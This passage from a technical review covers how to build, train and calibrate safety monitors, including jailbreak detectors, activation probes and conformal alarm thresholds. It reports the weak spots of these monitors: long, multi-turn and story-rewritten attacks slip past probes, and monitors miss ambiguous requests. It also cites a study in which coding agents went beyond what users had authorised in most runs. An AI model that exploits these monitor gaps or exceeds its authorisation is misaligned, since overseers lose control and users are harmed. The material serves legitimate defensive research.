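| 1,000 attempts at data theft | Synthetic | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | Planted in a study with paid testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks | Synthetic attacks inserted into real sessions | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
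| 91 unsafe actions in ambiguous tasks | Simulated sessions | 70% |

Some of the variation may come from changes to the monitor between March and August 2026. But even an unchanged monitor could produce rates this far apart, because an overall miss rate is an average over different kinds of harm:

overall miss rate = (share of ambiguous cases × miss rate on them) + (share of clear cases × miss rate on them)

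Suppose a monitor misses 80% of harmful actions when the user's permission is ambiguous and 5% when the action is clearly forbidden. If 16% of the harmful actions are ambiguous, the overall miss rate is 0.16 × 0.80 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 17%. If 88% are ambiguous, it rises to 71%. These numbers are invented, but they show how Anthropic's miss rate of 17% and the independent figure of 70% can both be right. Ji and colleagues explain that they built a stress test, with permitted and forbidden items close together, and that their result does not contradict Anthropic's. To predict the miss rate for a particular company, a developer would need to know how often its employees make ambiguous requests that lead the agent to overreach, which the stress test doesn't measure.

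### Thresholds set on curated prompts

False alarms also depend on the data, even though harmless examples are easy to find. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five jailbreak detectors on four open language models. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors use signals from inside the model, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is.

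They first set each alarm threshold using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. If s(x) is the detector's score for a prompt x and C is the calibration set, the threshold for a permitted false-alarm rate α is:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for all x in C

With α at 5%, about 190 of the 200 prompts score at or below the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in two public collections, ToxicChat and WildChat. The main detector, MTK, raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, the false alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

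Tehabsim and colleagues use the term calibration transfer for whether a threshold keeps its intended false-alarm rate when the harmless data change. Here the transfer mostly failed. The small calibration set explains only part of the excess, since chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK also did better when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the main problem was the kind of prompt in the calibration set. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts, 300 of them from Dolly. The Dolly prompts in the calibration set therefore scored as especially harmless, which made the threshold too low for real users' prompts.

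Calibrating on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate close to its target, but MTK then caught far fewer attacks. The table gives its results with two of the language models. The share of attacks caught is an average over twelve kinds of jailbreak:

| Measure | Model | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ToxicChat | Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% |
| False alarms on ToxicChat | Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% |
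| Attacks caught | Llama-2 | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Attacks caught | Llama-3 | 93.3% | 74.2% |

The high detection rates on curated data depended on a threshold that would annoy real users with false alarms. Small changes in the threshold could also greatly change the detection rate. For one kind of attack on Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A developer with unrepresentative harmless data could therefore misjudge both error rates, even with a perfect collection of attacks.

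The exact rates may not apply elsewhere because the four language models in this study are fairly small and old, an automatic process labelled the harmless WildChat prompts, and WildChat differs from current production traffic, as the tests of OpenAI's forecasts showed. But the same problem appeared across several detectors and in both collections of real prompts.

A comparison of industrial monitors also found that error rates carried over poorly from simulation. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely inserted simulated attacks into both and limited false alarms to 0.1% of readings, or about three a day. In one attack that made the flow oscillate, the best classical statistical detector flagged every affected reading in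 the simulator but only 6% in the real recordings.

The ranking of the detectors was more stable, although about 22% of pairs changed order. Blakely found a positive but not statistically significant association between the two rankings. The two processes also share no equipment, so the difference in detection rates may have causes other than the simulation. A developer could reasonably use a simulator to choose a few promising monitors, but should measure their error rates on real data.

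### Dividing the work between the sources

Developers can best estimate the false-alarm rate from real harmless runs, because these are plentiful and include the odd requests that real people make. They can use simulated failures to check whether the monitor responds to each known kind of harm. The few real failures are most valuable for testing the finished monitor, so developers should avoid using them to train it or set its threshold.

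*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a project that divided its data similarly. The researchers were building programs to find flaws in tests of AI agents, but their natural transcripts contained few clear examples, so they created synthetic ones for development. They excluded these synthetic examples from the final evaluation.

Simulation also allows comparisons that ordinary records rarely contain. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous coding tasks and gave each one a harmless twin with the same request and command. A command to clean up a project might delete temporary files in one version and the source code in the other, depending on a script that the command runs. A monitor that reads only the command can't tell them apart. The monitor that Wu and colleagues developed first runs the command in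 an isolated copy and checks what it does. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with this monitor and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Their monitor blocked only 1% of the harmless twins, but that figure doesn't predict its false-alarm rate in ordinary work, where few tasks resemble these.

Simulated data can cover many kinds of harm without reproducing how often each occurs. *DataTrace* (2026) compares faults that researchers inserted into data-processing systems with ten real incidents. The real faults were almost all logic errors that produced no error message, while the inserted ones included many structural faults. The total variation distance between the two sets of fault types was 1, the maximum, meaning they had no type in common. Ten incidents are too few to establish how common each type of real fault is, but they show that results averaged over inserted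 faults could be a poor forecast of results on real ones.

### Whether simulated failures are too easy

The strongest objection to this division is that simulated failures may be easier to detect than real ones. A developer could then train a monitor to recognise the obvious signs of an invented failure and wrongly conclude that the monitor covers that kind of harm. Mahmud's study provides direct evidence for this objection by comparing two kinds of bug in the same 42 hardware designs. Some were mistakes that language models had made when writing the code, and the others were made by automatically changing a single operation in correct code. Twelve reviewing models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%), with almost the same false-alarm rate (22% and 21%). Mahmud suggests that an artificial change stands out, whereas a language model's mistake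 is part of code written to look right.

Artificial failures can also be poor training data. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) describes a classifier for detecting damage on industrial containers. Trained on synthetic defects alone, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.70, meaning that a random damaged item had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a random undamaged one. Trained on 10% of the real defects, it reached 0.88. Synthetic defects had worked as well as real ones on a standard benchmark, so good results there would have given the developer false confidence. Language-model monitors trained on synthetic text carry a similar risk.

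Training on synthetic data can work almost as well as training on real data. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a detector for attacks on computer networks that had an F1 score of 0.96 on real traffic after training on synthetic traffic, and 0.97 after training on real traffic. F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms. The score fell to 0.87 when the researchers mixed the two sources without controlling the proportions of attacks and harmless traffic, so combining synthetic and real data can give worse results than using either alone.

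Developers can make simulated failures more realistic by starting from real incidents. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) based 69 kinds of task on documented accidents, known security flaws and the behaviour of real software tools. One group of tasks draws on the software company GitLab's accidental deletion of a production database in 2017. The researchers varied the wording to produce 2,208 prompts, and a program identified what the agent had changed by comparing files and services before and after each run. The agent used real tools where possible and imitations of those too large to run in the test. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent acted, it went beyond what the user had authorised. This is a much better source of failures than asking someone to invent dangerous commands, though the researchers did not check whether these failures are as hard for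 a monitor to detect as real accidents.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to use simulated failures to estimate a monitor's miss rate in operation, but a weaker reason to exclude them from development. If a monitor misses most simulated database deletions, its developer has found something worth investigating, whatever the miss rate in real use. Catching most of them is less informative because the simulated deletions may have been too obvious.

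Real failures can reveal this problem only if there are enough of them. With Mahmud's rates, a test on 50 real failures would produce about three misses, and a test on 50 artificial ones about one. The developer couldn't distinguish this difference from chance. Fifty real failures might also include only one or two examples of some kinds of harm, and none of others. For those kinds, the developer has no good estimate of the miss rate and should not present the simulated rate as one.

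### Spending a labelling budget

Suppose a developer has capacity for 2,000 human reviews, each taking a few minutes. The developer doesn't yet know that the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of about 17%. One real action in 1,000 is harmful.

If the developer uses all the reviews on randomly chosen real actions, they will find about two harmful ones, far too few to estimate a miss rate. The monitor will also raise about eight false alarms, which puts the false-alarm rate between 0.2% and 0.8%. Reviewing only simulated failures would give a precise estimate of the monitor's miss rate on those failures, but no false-alarm rate.

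A better plan is to split the budget:

| Task | Reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the monitor on 50,000 real actions and review only its alarms | About 240 | About 200 false alarms, for a rate of 0.35% to 0.46% |
| Check a sample of automatically labelled simulated failures | 400 | 20 checked examples of each of 20 kinds of harm |
| Review real actions that other evidence makes suspicious | About 1,360 | About 68 real failures, if one in 20 is harmful |

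Measuring the false-alarm rate takes little work because harmful actions are so rare. The developer doesn't have to confirm that each of the roughly 49,760 actions that raised no alarm is harmless, since counting a few harmful ones among them barely changes the rate. The developer can't skip those actions when measuring the miss rate. About 40 of the alarms will be real failures, but a test set made up only of failures the monitor caught would give a miss rate of zero.

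To find real failures for the test, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as complaints, work that users later reversed, or damage discovered afterwards. The developer can include commands that users refused, but the tester study suggests that relying on them alone would make the monitor look better than it is. If the monitor misses 12 of the 68 failures, the estimated miss rate is 18%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 28%. That interval is still wide, and the estimate covers only harms that left some trace.

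Halving the width of that interval would require about four times as many failures, and finding them would take more than 5,000 reviews at the same discovery rate. The developer might do better to spend a second budget on other kinds of evidence, especially if all 68 failures came from complaints. For example, reviewing sessions with unexplained changes to important files could uncover failures that users never noticed.

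## Training the monitor on the collected runs

A developer with labelled runs can train a classifier to recognise which observations tend to come before harm, or use the runs to estimate a model of how the system moves from one state to the next and calculate the risk from that model. If the system is a neural network with accessible internals, the developer can also train a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, which are the numbers the network calculates while processing an input.

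| Monitor | What training requires | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier or forecaster | Observations and labels | Works on any black box and runs quickly | Needs many runs |
| Learned model of the system | The true state at every step and a list of possible states | Can express doubt about rarely visited states | Becomes slow with many states |
| Probe | Activations and labels | Adds almost no computing cost | Can fail on inputs unlike its training data |

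### Learning directly from observations

A direct monitor can estimate the probability of harm, or it can forecast a measurement and raise an alarm if the forecast crosses the safety limit. Sharifi and colleagues built a forecaster for their taxiing aircraft using 1,996 simulated runs with different times of day, cloud cover, starting positions and headings. The forecaster received nine seconds of the aircraft's distances from the centreline, the camera network's estimates and the conditions of the run, and predicted the distance for each of the next three seconds, roughly the time a person needs to take over.

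The monitor forecasts a range of possible distances and their probabilities. If the most likely distance is 4 metres but there is a 5% chance of exceeding the 5-metre limit, a cautious developer can base the alarm on the upper end of the range. Forecasting distance also lets the monitor learn from harmless runs, because every second of taxiing shows how the distance changes.

A Temporal Fusion Transformer, which combines fixed conditions with changing measurements, performed best of the four neural networks compared. The error in its median forecasts of the distance was about 40% of the next best network's. In a second test, on a simulated car with only 175 short episodes, its median forecasts were no better than the others', but its forecasts of the upper end, which matter most for warnings, were still the most accurate.

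Sharifi and colleagues trained on the earlier part of each run and tested on the end of the same run. This stops the forecaster from learning from the future, but the test contains no new runs. In many of the simulations, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. If it was already doing so in the training part, a forecaster could predict the later violation just by assuming that the aircraft would keep following that line. Testing on whole runs kept out of training would be harder and would better measure how the forecaster would perform on a new flight.

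### Learning a model of the system

A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities, while an observer sees only readings that depend on the state. The interval version used by Skurka and colleagues replaces each probability with a range. A developer must first list the states and the possible moves between them, then learn the ranges from simulated runs that record the true states.

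Suppose a vehicle near a runway can be waiting, rolling towards the runway, or on it. An approaching plane's camera gives the same reading, "vehicle at the edge", whether the vehicle is waiting or rolling. A waiting vehicle has to start rolling before it can enter the runway. In the simulator's records, 100 steps begin with a waiting vehicle, and it starts to roll in 20 of them. Only 10 steps begin with a rolling vehicle, and it enters the runway in 5 of them.

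An ordinary hidden Markov model would use the observed frequencies, 0.2 and 0.5. The interval method starts with a wide range for each probability, say 0.05 to 0.95, and updates both ends:

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

N is the number of new steps from that state, k is the number in which the vehicle made the move, and n is the weight of the old range, as if it came from n earlier steps. With n = 10, the results are:

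| Move | Observed | Range of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to rolling | 20 of 100 | 0.186 to 0.268 |
| Rolling to on the runway | 5 of 10 | 0.275 to 0.725 |

The second range is much wider because the simulator rarely visited that state. If new frequencies fall outside the old range, the method uses a smaller value of n so that the old data count for less.

Suppose the vehicle is waiting when the approach begins, and one step later the camera still reports "vehicle at the edge". The risk that the vehicle will be on the runway after one more step is the probability that it has started rolling multiplied by the probability that a rolling vehicle enters the runway. Given the ranges, this risk is between 0.186 × 0.275 = 0.05 and 0.268 × 0.725 = 0.19. The observed frequencies alone give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

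The monitor reports the highest value, 0.19. As long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges, this score can't be lower than the ideal monitor's, so the monitor is cautious in the sense defined earlier. In a larger model, many sequences of states can explain the same readings, and a program has to search for the probabilities that give the highest risk.

The gap between the highest and lowest risk, 0.14 in the example, shows where the model needs more data. Skurka and colleagues use this gap in a process they call conformance testing. Their program draws new sequences of readings, calculates the gap for each, and stops if the average gap is small enough. Otherwise, it restarts the simulator from states that could have produced the uncertain readings. In the example, if the frequencies stayed the same, another 90 steps starting with a waiting vehicle would reduce the gap only to 0.12,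 while 90 starting with a rolling vehicle would reduce it to 0.06. Collecting data this way requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state.

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems, including the landing plane, a pair of robots and a game of snakes and ladders. They compared it with two direct monitors, a regression model and a neural network with conformal prediction, and gave each the maximum number of samples the interval method had used. In nearly every test, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous situations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. This is possible because "ideal" here means having the smallest average error, not the fewest misses. Both direct monitors were considerably less accurate.

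Both methods received the same number of samples, but the interval method also received the true states and the list of possible moves, which gave it an advantage. Skurka and colleagues also point out that the neural network was designed for systems without randomness. When they withheld some of the variables that define the states, the interval method lost its guarantee of reaching the ideal monitor with enough data, and in snakes and ladders it sometimes underestimated the risk. The results are good evidence that a model helps when developers know the states, but weaker evidence that it would help with a car in city traffic, where nobody can list every state.

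The comparison with ordinary hidden Markov models is fairer, since both methods use the same structure. The ordinary model, which uses single probabilities instead of ranges, underestimated the risk in almost half of the situations in one robot problem, though usually only slightly. In a problem designed to have dangerous states that the simulator almost never reached, the ordinary model sometimes rated a high risk as low. The interval monitor made the safer mistake of overestimating the risk there.

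In one robot problem, refinement produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states, but it made little difference in a small version of the landing problem. Model size was a bigger obstacle. Learning did not finish within 12 hours for the largest landing model, which had about 21,500 states, and every method produced a monitor that was far from ideal for the next largest. Speed may matter too. In a robot problem with about 2,200 states, one risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for the regression model.

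### Creating failures by degrading the inputs

If a camera-based component rarely fails on the images a developer has, the developer can degrade the images until it does. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe this method. The researchers, from the universities of York and Oxford, used a classifier that recognises speed-limit signs and had 98% accuracy on 4,110 test images. They added haze by mixing each pixel's colour x with a haze colour C:

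x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single block of colour. They also blurred the images by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. After looking at the results, they capped haze at 0.8 and blur at 0.6 to avoid unrealistic images. Five levels of each gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images.

Vardal and colleagues then ran the sign classifier on each of the 25 sets. They gave every image in a set the same label, according to the classifier's accuracy on that set:

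| Classifier's accuracy on the set | Number of sets | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limit its top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Hand over to a person or stop |

A second neural network, the monitor, learned to predict the label from the image alone. It was right for 92% of test images, compared with 60% for a program that always answered "drive normally". In operation, the monitor can run without the correct reading of the sign.

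The labels describe the viewing conditions for a set of images and do not record whether the classifier read each image correctly. If the classifier misreads a quarter of the images in a set, every image is still labelled "drive normally", and a monitor that reproduced the labels perfectly would raise no alarm on the misread signs. Developers who need warnings about individual mistakes would have to label each image as read correctly or misread.

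The test was also easy. The researchers shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so nearly every test image had other versions of the same photograph in the training set. Both sets used the same 25 combinations of haze and blur, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how well the monitor would handle snow, glare or a lens with dirt on one side. Vardal and colleagues call the example a simple demonstration and plan to study more realistic, uneven degradation.

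### Reading a language model's activations

Probes add little computation to a language model because they use activations the model already calculates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads every prompt, and the findings informed Google's use of probes in its Gemini products.

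A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces a set of activations for each. The probe scores every token and combines the scores into one for the whole prompt. The published training set has 3,175 examples, made up of 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages. The training data for most of the probes included no long prompts because storing the activations of up to a million tokens takes a lot of space.

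The test set did include long prompts, which the researchers made by adding large amounts of computer code to short requests. The table shows how much this mattered:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
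| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-average probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all tokens. If an attack has 200 tokens that each score 5, and the other 899,800 tokens each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens still add up. The alarm thresholds may also have contributed to the misses, since the researchers chose them without using any long prompts.

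Using the highest token score instead of an average solves the dilution problem but causes false alarms, because some of a million harmless tokens will score highly by chance. One probe of this kind missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues had more success with a rolling average, taking a weighted average over every run of 10 neighbouring tokens and keeping the highest result. A stray token affects this score less than an attack does, because an attack usually raises several neighbouring scores together. The method worked without any long training examples.

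Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. The researchers also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade passed on about 8% of prompts and had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

These repairs helped much less with other changes in the data. The rolling-average probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the training set had so few. It also missed 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs found one that performed about as well as the rolling average. Its advantage was smaller on the test prompts than during the search, which Kramár and colleagues attribute partly to the search favouring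 designs that had scored well by chance.

### How much synthetic data a probe needs

Developers often train probes on conversations written by language models, so they need to know how many to generate and how varied to make them. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. The tests used 14 collections, each with a different kind of conversation. For instruction-following, one kind involved needless refusals and another answers that contradicted a document.

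The study measures how much data a probe needs by its half-gain size, the number of training examples at which it has made half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following. When the generating models were given detailed instructions, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 reduced the AUROC by at most 0.06 for high-stakes and harmful conversations, and by 0.08 to 0.21 for instruction-following.

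Checkervarty tested one possible explanation, that each kind of instruction failure is harder to learn, by training probes on one kind at a time. The half-gain size was only 7 to 11 synthetic examples for all three concepts. The concepts differed more in coverage, meaning how far examples of one kind help a probe recognise the others. When the training set left out the kind used in the test, high-stakes probes kept 95% of their improvement and harmful-reply probes 90%, but instruction-following probes kept only about two-thirds.

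A developer can estimate the effect of coverage before seeing any real traffic. Let K be the number of kinds, and let T be the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The half-gain size for the mixed set is then roughly the size for one kind multiplied by:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If one kind teaches the probe everything about the others, T is 1 and so is R. If it teaches nothing, T is 0.5, the result of guessing, and R equals K. The synthetic data gave these results:

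| Concept | K | T | R from the formula | R measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.98 | 1.1 | About 1 |
| Harmful replies | 4 | 0.86 | 1.8 | About 2 |
| Instruction-following | 6 | 0.80 | 3.0 | About 5 |

The formula is accurate enough to show that instruction-following needs more data, but not exactly how much. Its estimates were within a factor of two for 8 of 13 synthetic kinds, and for 12 of 14 in a repeat of the test with real conversations.

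Adding synthetic examples did not always make a probe perform as well as one trained on real data. Probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on synthetic examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. For some kinds of examples, AUROC rose by up to 0.23 when a language model read samples of the target conversations and wrote the generation prompts from them. If a probe stops improving too early, a developer should therefore try changing how the examples are written before paying for more.

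The study covered three concepts and mostly one probe design, so the exact sample sizes may not apply to other monitors. It also limited conversations to 1,024 tokens. A few dozen examples might be enough for conversations that short, but the Gemini results show that the same probe could still fail on a long prompt.

### Common faults and their signs

A monitor may learn to recognise the simulator instead of the danger. This is especially likely if all the harmful runs are simulated and all the harmless ones are real, because the monitor can then separate them by cleaner sensor readings or a language model's writing style. One sign is that its score changes when a developer alters something irrelevant, such as image noise or wording, but hardly changes when the developer removes the dangerous part. Another is a high false-alarm rate on harmless simulated runs.

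Training and testing on matched pairs can expose this fault. In 9 of Checkervarty's 14 test collections, the harmful or disobedient reply and its acceptable counterpart answer the same user message, so a probe that recognises only the topic does no better than guessing. Kramár and colleagues used harmless conversations about cybersecurity for a similar purpose. One of their linear probes missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations, apparently because it had learned to detect the topic more than the intention.

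A monitor trained on too few kinds of failure can do very well on those kinds but miss others. Developers can check for this by leaving one kind out of training and testing the monitor on it. For example, the developers of the road-sign monitor could train it on haze alone and test it on blur. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the monitor will also miss kinds of failure nobody has collected. Adding more examples of the same kinds won't solve the problem, even if it improves the overall test result.

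Labels can also depend on information that the monitor won't have at run time, such as when a simulated vehicle enters the runway because its driver misheard an instruction. More runs or a larger network won't help a camera-based monitor with this, but another input, like radio traffic, might.

Information of this kind can also leak into the monitor's inputs. Sharifi and colleagues gave their forecaster the aircraft's exact past distances from the simulator, but a real aircraft would have to measure them with satellite positioning or another sensor. Before relying on such a forecaster, developers should add realistic measurement errors to its inputs and test it again. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the forecaster depended on the simulator's precision.

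## Setting the alarm threshold

A trained monitor produces a risk score, and its developer must decide which scores should raise an alarm. Developers often choose a round number such as 0.5, but the same threshold can affect monitors very differently. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two publicly available camera-based detectors on the same 4,306 images. With a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images that showed fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. Reducing both miss rates to about 5% required a threshold of about 0.28 for the first detector and 0.42 for the second.

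Conformal prediction can set the alarm threshold from the monitor's scores on past failures. The developer chooses e, the highest acceptable miss rate, and the method returns a threshold whose expected miss rate is at most e.

### Deriving the threshold from ranks

Suppose a developer has N failing runs not used in training. The developer sorts their scores from most to least alarming and sets the threshold at the kth score. The monitor then raises an alarm on any run whose score is at least that alarming.

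If a new failing run is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places among them. The monitor catches it in the first k places and misses it in the rest, so:

expected miss rate = (N + 1 − k) / (N + 1)

Tied scores can only make the miss rate lower. To keep it at or below e, the developer needs k to be at least (N + 1)(1 − e), and rounds up to a whole number:

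k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − e)⌉

With 50 failures and a limit of 10%, (N + 1)(1 − e) is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to k = 46. Five of the 51 places lie beyond the threshold, so the expected miss rate is 5/51, or 9.8%.

This threshold misses four of the 50 calibration failures, or 8%. A threshold at the 45th score would miss exactly 10% of them, but its expected miss rate on new failures is 6/51, or 11.8%. The expected rate is higher because the developer fitted the threshold to the original 50 failures.

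Harmless runs don't affect the bound because the miss rate is calculated from failing runs only. The bound applies only to the mix of failures used to calculate it. If a simulator search produced mostly one kind of failure, the bound doesn't apply to the failures that occur in operation.

The strictest useful threshold is the score of the least alarming failure, which gives an expected miss rate of 1/(N + 1) for N failures. With 50 failures, this is about 2%. For a stricter limit, the formula gives k = 51, but there is no 51st score, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm on every run. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the smallest usable number of failures as (1 − e)/e, where e is the limit on the miss rate. A limit of 1% therefore needs at least 99 failures.

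### An average over calibration sets

The 9.8% figure is an average over all the sets of 50 failures the developer might have collected. If the developer's set happened to contain unusually obvious failures, the developer would set the threshold too far towards the alarming end, and the monitor would miss more than 9.8% of later failures until the threshold was changed.

Lindemann and colleagues explain that the true miss rate varies from set to set according to a beta distribution, provided that the scores are continuous and the calibration data are separate from the training data. For 50 failures and k = 46, its standard deviation is:

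√[5 × 46 / (51² × 52)] ≈ 0.041

The true miss rate is typically within about 4 percentage points of the average, but it has a 43% chance of being above 10% and an 11% chance of being above 15%. With 500 failures and the same limit, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 data sets and chose the threshold for each that kept the error rate in that data set at or below 5%. The true error rate was below 5% for only about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation, which estimates the error on one part of the data at a time, did no better.

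Their solution is to choose k so that the true miss rate is unlikely to exceed e for the one calibration set the developer has. The probability that it does is at most:

Σ (N choose j) (1 − e)^j e^(N − j), summed from j = k to N

Tong and colleagues take the smallest k that brings this sum below a chosen value, such as 5%. For 50 failures and a limit of 10%, that moves the threshold from the 46th score to the 49th:

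| | 46th score | 49th score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration failures missed | 4 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Expected miss rate | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% | 43% | 3.4% |

The 49th score usually causes more false alarms, because the monitor has to react to less alarming runs. The method also needs more failures. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) gives the minimum as ln δ / ln(1 − e), where δ is the permitted chance of exceeding the limit. This is the same formula as for failure-free simulator runs. With δ at 5%, the two guarantees need at least this many failures:

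| Permitted miss rate | Limit holds on average | Limit holds with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

A company that calibrates a monitor once and installs it in thousands of vehicles has good reason to want the stronger guarantee, because all the vehicles will share one threshold and an unlucky calibration set would affect every one of them. The average is more informative for a team that recalibrates often with new failures.

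### Warnings for drivers and grasping robots

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of calibrating warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They adapted an older form of conformal prediction, which gives a separate guarantee for each class of data, to cover the unsafe class. Their method needs a prediction of what will happen next and a score for how safe that would be. It compares this score with the scores of past situations that turned out to be unsafe.

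The first test used a warning system for drivers. An existing program, Trajectron++, predicted the movements of nearby traffic. The score was the predicted distance to other road users, adjusted so that those in the car's path counted as closer. The data included 952 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore and about 16,000 from the ride-hailing company Lyft, and each collection had roughly 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. Across 100 random divisions of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound, and the false-alarm rate on the Boston and Singapore scenes was generally well below 1%.

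The second test used simulated attempts by a robot to pick up objects. A neural network estimated the probability that each grasp would succeed, and the monitor raised an alarm if the estimate was too low. With e at 5%, the monitor missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With e at 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. Random scores contain no information about danger, so catching 95% of failures requires raising an alarm in about 95% of all cases. A developer who reports only that a monitor meets its conformal bound therefore hasn't shown that it can tell dangerous situations from safe ones.

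Having too few failures can also force up the false-alarm rate. Luo and colleagues proved that if a monitor has N calibration failures, uses only the order of the scores and must keep its miss rate to at most e, it will raise false alarms on at least 1 − (N + 1)e of harmless runs. With 50 failures and a limit of 1%, that is 49%. The monitor could meet the limit by setting its threshold at the least alarming failure and raising alarms at random on about half of the runs the threshold doesn't flag, but so many false alarms would make it of little use. Luo and colleagues recommend having about one and a half times the minimum number of failures, or around 30 for a limit of 5%.

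A high-confidence guarantee needs less data than they suggest. They argue that it needs far more data, in proportion to 1/e² instead of 1/e, and their formula gives about 600 failures for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. That formula relies on a general inequality. The exact calculation used by Tong and colleagues needs only 59 failures, although with exactly 59 the developer has to set the threshold at the least alarming failure.

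Later work on robots uses the same rule. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes using robot actions that caused a spill to set a threshold that limits the chance of accepting another action that would cause one.

### The flight-test monitor step by step

The study of test pilots by Feldman and colleagues combines simulation, training and calibration in one example. The United States Air Force's test pilot school supplied a simple flight model. The model uses linear equations to describe the aircraft's sideways angle to the airflow, its rolling and its turning. Engineers know the numbers in those equations only within a range.

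1. **Collecting the runs.** The program simulates the rudder doublet with aircraft drawn at random from that range, recording six measurements every 0.05 seconds. It stops once 50 flights have broken the 0.5 g limit, and keeps the safe ones too.
2. **Choosing the moment.** For each unsafe flight, the program goes back 0.25 seconds from the violation, which is five time steps. It stores the three most recent sets of measurements at that point, 18 numbers in all. It also takes 50 such observations from each safe flight.
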